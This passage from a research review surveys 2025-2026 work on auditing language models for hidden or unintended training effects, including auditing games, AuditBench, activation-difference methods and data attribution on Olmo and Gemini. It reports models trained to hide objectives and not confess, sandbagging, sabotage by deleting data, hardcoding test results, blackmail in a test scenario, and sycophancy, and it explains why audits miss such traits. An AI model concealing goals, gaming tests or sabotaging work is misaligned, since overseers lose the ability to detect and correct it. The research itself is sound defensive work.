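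Fine-tuning therefore brought out the bias, but the base model mostly determined its direction. "Pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models, including their architectures and sizes. The near-zero scores may only mean that base models often fail to answer the question properly. If so, fine-tuning would have exposed an existing tendency by making the models answer. The experiment covered only SFT, so it does not show whether training on human preferences can override the effects of pretraining.

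## 2025 to 2026: Testing the methods on models whose changes are known

Nobody has a complete list of the side effects in a commercial release, so researchers can use new prompts to confirm a difference that a method reports, but not to find out what the method missed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raised this problem about the company's own audits with the question "Did our audit catch everything?"

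Researchers can create the list by deliberately training a behavior into a model. They keep the behavior secret from the people or programs that search for it, and count how often the search succeeds.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of writing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented reward-model biases, which Kocher and colleagues later used to test Diff Mining. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

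Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and unusual ways of prompting. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. Because only one team was limited to prompts, the game is not enough to tell how much the extra access helped.

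The unusual prompts worked because the model had learned not to reveal its biases mainly when replying as the assistant. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and 1.2% of samples contained information about the biases. In third-person sampling, the model continues a plain-text description of the assistant, and 11.4% of samples did.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, training it on the same documents but using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. After the model was trained not to confess, both techniques revealed almost nothing. The model also exploited five biases that were left out of the DPO data, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

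An SAE trained on the original Llama gave a better lead. The researchers looked at the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One of them also activated where the model inserted a country's population in parentheses, added needless decimal places or recommended a movie, which were all among the invented biases. In the original Llama, this latent responded mostly to technical text, including text about machine learning. The researchers already knew the biases when they looked, though, and are unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditor who didn't.

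*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with ten models, some of which deliberately performed badly on tests. Several techniques, including SAEs, looked promising only after the game, when the investigators knew which models were sandbagging. The paper therefore does not treat those later results as strong evidence that the techniques would have identified the sandbagging models during the game.

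### Replacing the human teams with agents

People cannot play the same game twice, and one or four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could chat with the Marks model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering alternatives. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed both the interpretability tools and the data search to succeed. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

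*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, all built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from conversations demonstrating it, and half from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT on discreet replies or KTO, a preference method that also penalizes confessions. They report that KTO reduced the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

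An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the investigation succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any guess matched.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | No | 30.9% |
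| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's reply for it | No | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | No | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, another language model supplied a varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, they scored about 35%, no better than chat alone. Prompt variety therefore mattered as much as the technique.

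Whether access to the model's internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average effect of five tools that use this access, compared with chat alone.

| Behavior learned from | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | SFT | Under 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
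| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, the SAE raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although two of the prompt-only tools reached 15.

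AuditBench's internal tools examined only the trained model and never subtracted the original Llama's activations, so the benchmark does not test before-and-after comparison. Its answer key also lists only the behaviors the researchers deliberately trained in, so an agent that found a real side effect of the training would get no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem when they note that the models may have other quirks.

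### Adding innocent models

Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested for these by including two harmless models among five. The other three were trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal work.

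A human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, using transcripts and reports from an automated agent. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained sabotage and statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of transcripts. Many of the harmless models' transcripts also showed some misbehavior, so the averages were similar. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

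The result also depended on which model served as the reference. All three saboteurs would have looked clearly worse than the public Claude Sonnet 4.5, but so would the two harmless models. That comparison would have detected the effects of the extra training without distinguishing harmful training from harmless training.

### The activation difference lens

A method that does use the earlier model is the activation difference lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Both models process the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts, and the researchers record the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

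δⱼ = average over all texts of (activations after − activations before)

Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one text and leaves what training added to all of them.

The researchers interpret δⱼ in two ways. The first is to decode it into words, mainly with a technique called Patchscope. They prompt the model to repeat words, insert a scaled copy of δⱼ where the next word should be, and record the tokens the model is most likely to write. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The second is to steer with δⱼ, adding the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent while the model answers unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers produced a response that mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

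They tested ADL on 33 narrowly trained models. A GPT-5 agent received the decoded tokens and steered answers, and had to describe what each model had learned. Another agent received only ordinary answers but could send more prompts. An LLM grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the general subject.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
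|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage held when the researchers used other models as graders. ADL therefore reveals much more about these models than 50 prompts do, but the agent usually missed most of the details even with ADL.

### Why narrowly trained models are too easy

All the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common. A model can reduce its training loss by representing that common subject all the time, even in text about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the training's effect in the direction of δ alone:

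edited activations = after − ((after − before) · d) × d

Here d is δ scaled to length 1. The edit made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear because edits in unrelated directions also disrupted that model.

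The agent identified the narrow subject about equally well when the researchers used the base model as "before", even though the difference then included all the chat training as well as the narrow training. But when they applied ADL to ordinary chat training alone, they found little or no readable trace. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for models with ordinary alignment training, because the trace in them is artificially strong.

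Mixing ordinary data into the training weakens the traces that ADL detects. The researchers added web text to the 40,000 documents they used to implant false beliefs. With only 4,000 web texts, the traces were much weaker, and with 40,000, no agent averaged above 2. The added text also made the models learn the false beliefs less well, especially Llama, which explains part of the weakening. This effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, so a model can keep most of an implanted change even when ADL can no longer detect it. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining still worked in some of these harder cases, but it too has had little testing on ordinary alignment training.

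The warning also applies to Delta-Crosscoder's success on ten out of ten models, all narrowly trained. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, though they report similar results without it. They describe the method as having no false positives because it found a relevant latent in every model, but that measures misses. In most of the models, only the highest-ranked of the three latents they examined affected the trained behavior, so an auditor would also have had to rule out the other two.

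### Confounds in a comparison with the base model

A narrowly trained model and the model it was trained from can usually answer the same prompts in the same format. Comparing a base model with an assistant is harder because several things besides the training can differ.

In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the chat template alone made aligned models' calibration somewhat worse. The direct control is to test both the base and aligned models with and without the chat template. Averaging over many templates also keeps one lucky choice from deciding the result. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) averaged over 24 randomly drawn templates for each condition. Averaging doesn't help if every template suits the aligned model better than the base model, so both models still need to be tested in both formats.

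**Sampling settings.** Karouzos and colleagues used the same temperature for every Olmo 3 checkpoint, but settings vary more across published results for reasoning models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that developers had tested their models with different temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens, numbers of repeats, software and hardware. Researchers can control for this by running both models on the same system and checking whether the difference between them persists across a range of temperatures.

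Repeated runs are still needed at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that, for one model, identical reruns at temperature zero changed whether the answer was correct on 8% of questions.

**Assistant text before alignment training.** Olmo 3's base model had already trained on instruction data and written-out reasoning during midtraining. Text that isn't a conversation can also affect an assistant's behavior. Half the AuditBench models learned their behaviors from documents describing how an assistant called PRISM-4 had behaved in tests. Those models were already finished assistants, and they trained on a concentrated set of such documents, so the result doesn't show how much scattered descriptions of AI in web data matter. For Olmo 3, a researcher can use a checkpoint from before midtraining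 as an additional baseline and search the public data for the behavior. For most other models, neither the checkpoint nor the data is available, so the comparison can only measure what changed after the released base model.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight attempts per problem.

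| Seed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 46.2 | 36.7 | 45.0 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| 1024 | 51.2 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 27.1 | 39.2 |
| 65536 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 22.5 | 37.1 |

The averages are within about two points of each other, but the scores on the AIME 2026 competition differ by almost seven. Someone with only the third run would have reported a much smaller gain over the starting model on that competition than someone with only the first, and might have looked for the cause in the recipe. Some of the variation comes from sampling the answers and some from the training itself. Separating them requires testing each run several times as well as repeating the training, which is why Han trained three copies of the Korean model. Repeating a full commercial training run would cost too much, but developers can repeat a single stage or use a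 smaller model.

**Judge error.** Errors in scoring matter most when a behavior is rare. If a judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose s, the share of real cases detected, is 90%, and f, the share of other cases wrongly flagged, is 5%. If training raises the true rate from 0% to 1%, the measured rate rises only from 5% to 5.85%, which is easy to miss. If training also changes the model's style so that f rises to 7%, the measured rate is 7.8%, and most of the measured increase comes from false positives.

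Treutlein and colleagues observed the background rate when their grader for subtle sabotage also flagged some responses from the harmless models. Graders that are simple programs make mistakes too. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, a Llama model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 responses to chemistry problems, but 17 of those 25 stated the correct value elsewhere. If a program read only the answer line, an alignment stage that taught the model to follow the format would appear to improve its chemistry.

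Researchers can control for changes in the judge's errors by having people label a sample of each model's responses and estimating the error rates separately for the models before and after training. A pooled estimate would hide a change like the one in Han's strict detector, which worked differently on the two models' text. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, people checked the answers that a lenient scoring rule accepted and a strict one rejected, and agreed with the lenient rule on 98.1% of them.

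If a researcher tests 1,000 latents or behaviors that are the same in both models, about 50 will appear to differ at the usual 5% significance threshold. Retesting the apparent differences on new prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did, would leave two or three of the 50. Correcting for multiple tests can also remove apparent differences, as it did with Yang's one significant crossover in pass@k.

Testing on new prompts doesn't help catch false differences that the method itself creates, as the L1 crosscoder did when it labeled shared concepts as unique to one model. To catch these, researchers need a comparison where the method should find nothing important, such as Kassem and colleagues' identical copy or, better, harmless models like the two in Treutlein and colleagues' game.

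### What a null result is worth

A search that finds nothing is informative only to the extent that it would have found something. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden behavior, and that a method detects such behaviors 58% of the time, the best score on AuditBench. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.20 × 0.42 / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 10%

On the AuditBench models that learned from conversations and were trained with KTO not to confess, the average success rate across tools was 22%. At that rate, the chance falls only to 16%. Both figures are optimistic, because the agent had ten guesses and the calculation assumes an auditor would recognize the right one.

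When researchers already know which behavior to look for, direct sampling gives a clearer limit on how often it occurs. If none of 500 responses shows the behavior, its true rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but only on prompts like the ones tested. For example, even a much larger sample of the same kind of prompts would probably not have revealed the behavior that Kempf and colleagues' pipelines missed.

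Internal methods also have incomplete coverage. Barez and colleagues imagine a search that finds no deception in 30% of a model's computations but leaves the other 70% unexamined. They also warn against inspecting only latents whose descriptions sound relevant, since a latent with a harmless description can contribute to harmful behavior. A report of no differences is therefore much more useful if it includes a test on a planted change of similar size, preferably one mixed with ordinary training data.

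### What a found difference still needs

Researchers who find a difference in latents first need to connect it to behavior. Steering can show that a direction influences what a model writes, but it may also affect other features, so Barez and colleagues advise against treating a steering result as a full explanation. Steering both the original and the fine-tuned model is more informative than steering one. Kassem and colleagues did this with a model trained on false claims about cakes. Before steering, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. It agreed with the claim when the researchers added a latent they had found in the fine-tuned model. The original model could evidently use the same direction, so its absence from normal responses did not mean that fine-tuning had created it from nothing.

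The change in behavior then has to appear without steering, on prompts that resemble real use, and, if training can be repeated, in more than one run. To attribute the change to alignment training, the researcher also needs a checkpoint from just before that training and a control run that leaves out the suspected data or reward. OpenAI reported no such control run for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

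Calling the change unintended also requires a record of what the developers wanted. The makers of a model organism have one, but an outsider studying a commercial model may have to rely on published specifications and release notes.

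## 2026: Tracing side effects to a training stage and to the data

To know what to fix, a developer has to find out what part of alignment training changed the model. OpenAI had measured the rise in mentions of goblins months before it traced the rise to the reward for one personality. In 2026, several groups looked for causes more systematically by identifying which training stage had introduced a behavior, then searching that stage's data for the examples responsible. Some also tried to predict a stage's effects from its data before training on it.

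### How much of Gemini's behavior comes from SFT

A developer can measure what later training stages contribute by leaving them out. In June 2026, Google DeepMind ran SFT on Gemini's usual data, starting from pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the resulting models with the production versions.

| Test | What Google DeepMind measured |
|---|---|
| Alignment dilemmas, adapted from the auditing tool Petri to fit in one prompt | Wrong decisions, and signs that the model knew it was in a test |
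| Safety prompts | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe responses to harmful ones |
| Speeding up an algorithm, with a timing script that the model cannot edit | Cheating |
| 50,000 anonymized user prompts from Google's AI Studio | Several unwanted behaviors in the reasoning and responses |

The SFT-only and production models scored about the same on all of these, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that SFT is therefore a good place to intervene. They caution that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

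The comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. LLM judges also did much of the scoring, and their errors may make the models look more alike than they are. Google DeepMind expects that many of the cases the judges flagged in the user prompts were false positives.

Readers of *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the post that reported the result, raised other doubts. One asked what counted as SFT, since training a model to imitate its own responses to a system prompt uses the same loss as ordinary SFT. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case the result would describe one company's training and not reinforcement learning in general. Work that OpenAI published the same month supports this objection. OpenAI added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a realistic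 reinforcement learning run, and scores on alignment tests improved broadly.

Evidence from other models is mixed too. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during training, and found that SFT mostly set them and preference training rarely changed them much. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested whether RLVR, the last stage, shifted Olmo 3 toward its grader's preferences. The test, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, trains a model on invented documents about what its grader and others, such as users, like, and then checks whose preferences the model follows. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found a shift toward the grader during RLVR, but vigji found none in Olmo 3. Olmo's preference training did change its behavior considerably, as the rest of this section explains.

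### Traits inherited from another model

If SFT causes an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits of SFT-only Gemini:

- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
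- **Date confusion.** It doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarizes documents with 2026 dates.
- **Blackmail.** It blackmails someone in a highly contrived test scenario.

The researchers considered seven explanations for why the traits survive filtering. Mild examples might slip past the filter. The model might infer from the remaining examples what kind of assistant it should be, then adopt that assistant's other traits. Pretraining might already have established the trait, or the SFT prompts might not specify the right behavior.

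To narrow these down, they kept the prompts the same and changed the source of the responses. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them in separate runs. One run used the responses already in that data. The others used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they came from Olmo 3's data. Since the base model and prompts were identical, the responses must have caused the difference. Scores in the other runs also tended to follow those of the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. The student was less confused about dates than its teacher but more prone to blackmail, so it wasn't simply copying. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on the teacher.

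Subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data, is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic found that it fails when the teacher and student have different base models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do.

The researchers then selected the prompts relevant to each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 where either response involved role-play. The pattern was the same for both traits.

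| Responses to the chosen prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo 3 data | Trait appears |
| Olmo 3 data | Gemini's | Trait does not appear |
| None, because the prompts were dropped | Gemini's | Trait remains |

Replacing Gemini's responses worked, but deleting them had almost no effect. A replacement shows the model another way to respond. Without that example, the model behaves in a way that fits the rest of its training. Google DeepMind doesn't know whether the model does this by inferring a whole persona or by generalizing from milder examples.

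The result for blackmail is harder to interpret. Almost every subset of Gemini responses tested affected blackmail, including one with only 89 prompts, so role-play is not the only source. Olmo 3 almost never blackmails, but it also rarely recognizes the opportunity. Some of the benefit of its data could come from making the student slightly worse at recognizing the opportunity too.

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Gemini's own data, but *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a simple way to reproduce both the inheritance of traits and its resistance to filtering without a company's SFT pipeline.

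### Filtering Olmo 3's SFT data

Rosser and Lee found the same resistance in Olmo 3. They trained a LoRA adapter for the midtrained 7B checkpoint on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the Think SFT data. They chose seven behaviors that had become more common, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

For each behavior, they ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it. The ranking methods included an LLM judge, a classifier trained on activations, and an estimate based on gradients. They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. For almost every behavior except refusal, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your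 feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use such phrases less. Stripping the bold markers from every training example didn't reduce the share of responses with bold text either.

The ranking methods can work when one narrow source causes the behavior. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made 18.7% of the model's answers to test questions misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that the LLM judge ranked highest lowered this share to zero, while removing 6,000 at random lowered it only to 13.9%.

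The failures probably occurred because the behaviors existed before SFT. When Rosser and Lee trained the adapter on coding problems alone, the model still leaned liberal and presented both sides of political questions. Because of Olmo 3's midtraining, even unrelated SFT examples could prompt the model to act like an assistant. Refusal, again the exception, did not increase with coding data alone.

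The experiment used a much lighter SFT stage than Ai2's. By Rosser and Lee's measure, the adapted model gave a usable assistant response 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Think model after SFT. Some of the behaviors may have increased only because the adapted model stayed in the assistant's role more often than the midtrained one. Full SFT could also teach some of these behaviors more directly, in which case filtering might work better.

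### Predicting changes in Olmo 3's values

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) measured the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expressed at each training stage. It found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. By contrast, preference training rarely changed much in *Value Drifts*.

Their test draws on nearly 44,000 questions, each of which lets a model favor one of two values. An LLM judge scores which value each response favors, and the results give a ranking of the model's values. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* found that such rankings sometimes predict what a model does on other prompts, but not consistently.

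Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of DPO from the preference pairs alone. They ran the preferred and rejected responses through the model before DPO and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each value, they also had a direction in the activations, based on example responses that express the value to different degrees. The prediction is a dot product:

predicted change in a value = average over all pairs of (preferred activations − rejected activations) · value direction

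Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average difference between preferred and rejected responses was (0.4, −0.2). If the direction for caution is (−0.6, 0.8), its dot product with that difference is −0.24 − 0.16 = −0.40. If the direction for playfulness is (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. The method predicts that playfulness will rise relative to caution. Only the order of the values matters, because any dataset may align somewhat with a given direction.

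The predicted order had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual order of the changes. This measure is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. But most of the change came from a lower tendency to refuse. Sun and colleagues think their method probably detected this single shift, which moves many safety-related values together. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than if the values had changed independently.

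The calculation also leaves out what the model would have written without further training. In another experiment, the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the data seemed to teach safety. But the model became less safe after DPO, because even the preferred responses were much less safe than the model's own.

### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces a known side effect back to the training data. The side effect appears in OLMo 2 7B when a harmful request comes with a distracting formatting instruction. One example asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words". The checkpoint before DPO usually refuses such requests, while the one after DPO complies much more often. Without the length limit, both checkpoints refuse.

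The method has three steps:

1. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. They ran both responses through the SFT model, subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant response, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, which they call a probe.
2. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, again using the SFT model.
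3. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction of the side effect.

They then edited the data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and measured harmful responses to 120 real user prompts of the same kind.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
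| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The researchers retrained the model, so these results show that the pairs helped cause the side effect. Removing the pairs did not hurt the model's mathematics or instruction following, or make it refuse more harmless requests, but swapping them slightly lowered its GSM8K score. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe worked better than an LLM judge or a gradient-based method, though both did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

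Goodfire suggests that many of the top pairs are mislabeled, because the preferred response complies with a harmful request. Whether a pair is mislabeled depends on what the developers wanted. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response is a refusal. Some developers would also prefer the poem. In a pair at the other end of the ranking, the preferred response is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The dataset contained conflicting examples of when to refuse, and the model learned more from those that favored compliance.

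### Predictive data debugging

The probe requires a side effect that someone has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find side effects before DPO began. They used Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3, and a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on Olmo 3's SFT data.

They trained an SAE on this model's activations and grouped latents that tend to be active together. A group might stand for refusals, for example, or for religious texts. For each group and each preference pair, they computed

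score = (latents active only in the preferred response − latents active only in the rejected response) / latents in the group

If a refusal group has four latents, and three of them are active only in the rejected response, the pair's score is −0.75.

They also sorted the preference pairs into clusters by the concepts in the two responses, ignoring which response was the preferred one. For each cluster of pairs and group of latents, they then compared

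difference = average score inside the cluster − average score outside it

The subtraction matters because preferred responses may activate more latents on every subject, for instance by being longer. If the refusal group averages −0.30 among pairs about crime fiction and +0.05 among the other pairs, the difference is −0.35, and the prediction is that DPO will teach the model to refuse less often on crime fiction. Bhalla and colleagues kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

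This version covers the whole dataset. Another groups the data by prompt to find lessons that apply only to certain requests. In both, a language model reads examples from each cluster and describes what they have in common.

To test the predictions, the researchers ran DPO, sampled responses from the model before and after it, and measured how much each group of latents changed. The dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-specific predictions accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). One reason for the difference may be that a typical prompt cluster, at about 0.1% of the data or roughly 260 pairs, is too small to change the model noticeably.

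The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test prompts came from Dolci, so it doesn't measure how well the method predicts behavior on other kinds of requests. It also compares latents with latents, and a large change in a latent may not matter to a user.

### What the predictions found and what could be repaired

The dataset-wide version predicted weaker refusals. In many Dolci pairs, the preferred response accepts a fictional excuse for a harmful request, such as a story set in a world without ethics. After DPO, the model complied with more harmful requests on standard tests, and so did three other models with up to 70 billion parameters. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

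The prompt-specific version revealed stranger effects. On sensitive topics, the model learned to add links, and nearly all those the researchers checked were invented. It praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed. It became better at naming the benchmark a question came from. It also wrote more fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills nearby fish, a request for which the rejected responses in Dolci were polite refusals.

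Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of repair:

- Filtering removes examples, or individual tokens, that teach the behavior.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the prompt during training, so that the model learns to show it only on request.
- Activation steering pushes the model toward the unwanted behavior during training, which leaves it less to learn from the data.
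- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the behavior from the reward: adjusted reward = reward − λ × score. With DPO, the researchers apply the correction to the ratio of probabilities that serves as the reward.

| Side effect | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Heavy formatting | Close to the level before DPO, with little loss of benchmark accuracy |
| Weaker refusals | Largely repaired by reward shaping, with most of DPO's benchmark gains kept |
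| Invented links | Significantly fewer, but more than before DPO |
| Sycophancy about physics | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| The fish stories | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| Naming benchmarks | Lower on average, but not significantly |

Repairs to formatting often changed more than the style they targeted. For example, training that discouraged bold text could also reduce tables and emoji, because the model represents these styles in related ways. Reward shaping with the sign reversed and a larger λ made models refuse harmful requests more often than they had before DPO.

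The narrow behaviors were harder to change because they overlap with broader ones. The researchers used a keyword search to delete the fish stories from the preference data, but the model still became somewhat more likely to write them. The SFT data contained a much larger cluster of similar stories. DPO, perhaps through its other examples of fan fiction, may have strengthened a tendency the model had already learned in SFT. Sycophancy was also common before DPO. Stronger reward shaping returned it to about the SFT level, and even stronger shaping only lowered benchmark scores.

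Bhalla and colleagues also introduced a side effect on purpose to test whether they could remove it. They rewrote 5% of the training data to mention goblins, which made the model mention them in about half its responses. All four repairs reduced these mentions. The test is useful, though a verbal tic is easy to target.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the same work to potential customers. The company is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for designing models, so it has an interest in favorable results. It acknowledges that the repairs were incomplete and suggests that rewriting the data may work better for the invented links. Outsiders can also check much of the work. Ai2 (2026) explains that Goodfire could trace effects to individual pairs because Olmo 3's training is fully open, though Ai2 has its own interest in showing that openness is useful. Few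 companies publish their preference data, so only the developers could use these methods on most commercial models.

### Does prediction replace comparison?

Every prediction described here relied on a before-and-after comparison for confirmation. Bhalla and colleagues needed models from before and after DPO to compute their R², and the retrained models showed which repairs worked. The preference data that seemed to teach safety made a model less safe, so anyone who looked only at the data would have been misled.

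However, prediction can make comparisons much more sensitive by suggesting where to look. Kempf and colleagues' pipelines missed a model's assumption that users were women because ordinary prompts didn't reveal it. General tests also missed the sycophancy about physics, but the preference data pointed to the prompts that exposed it. A developer could generate tests from each suspicious cluster and run them on the model before and after training.

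Predicting how changing one trait will affect others is still difficult. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports a contest based on 24 traits. Researchers had used SFT to make a model show more or less of each trait, then measured all 24. Entrants had to predict the results, mostly by writing a theory of which traits go together. The best entry's rank correlation with the results was 0.36, and the highest achievable was 0.85. The 0.36 excludes predictions the entrant left blank, and counting those as predictions of no change lowers it to 0.28. The contest is a weak test of methods like Goodfire's because entrants worked from general theories, not from the training examples.

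Reinforcement learning adds another problem because the model generates its own training data. A developer can inspect the prompts and the reward in advance, but not the responses that will be rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on different reinforcement learning pipelines. They hope that measurements will help settle the so far mostly qualitative debate about why misaligned traits spread, and let developers address the cause directly.

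Such pressures are easy to misjudge. Suppose, for example, that a model trains equally often on an easy task and a hard one, and the trait in question is that it mentions the grader.

| Task | Responses that mention the grader | Pass rate with a mention | Pass rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Within each task, responses that mention the grader pass as often as those that don't. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same task, so the reward puts no direct pressure on this trait, even though across both tasks responses that mention the grader pass 74% of the time and the others 26%. If mentions of the grader still became more common during training, something else would have to be the cause, such as another rewarded trait that tends to occur alongside them. The first step in finding the cause would be to measure how often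 the model mentions the grader at checkpoints before and after training.
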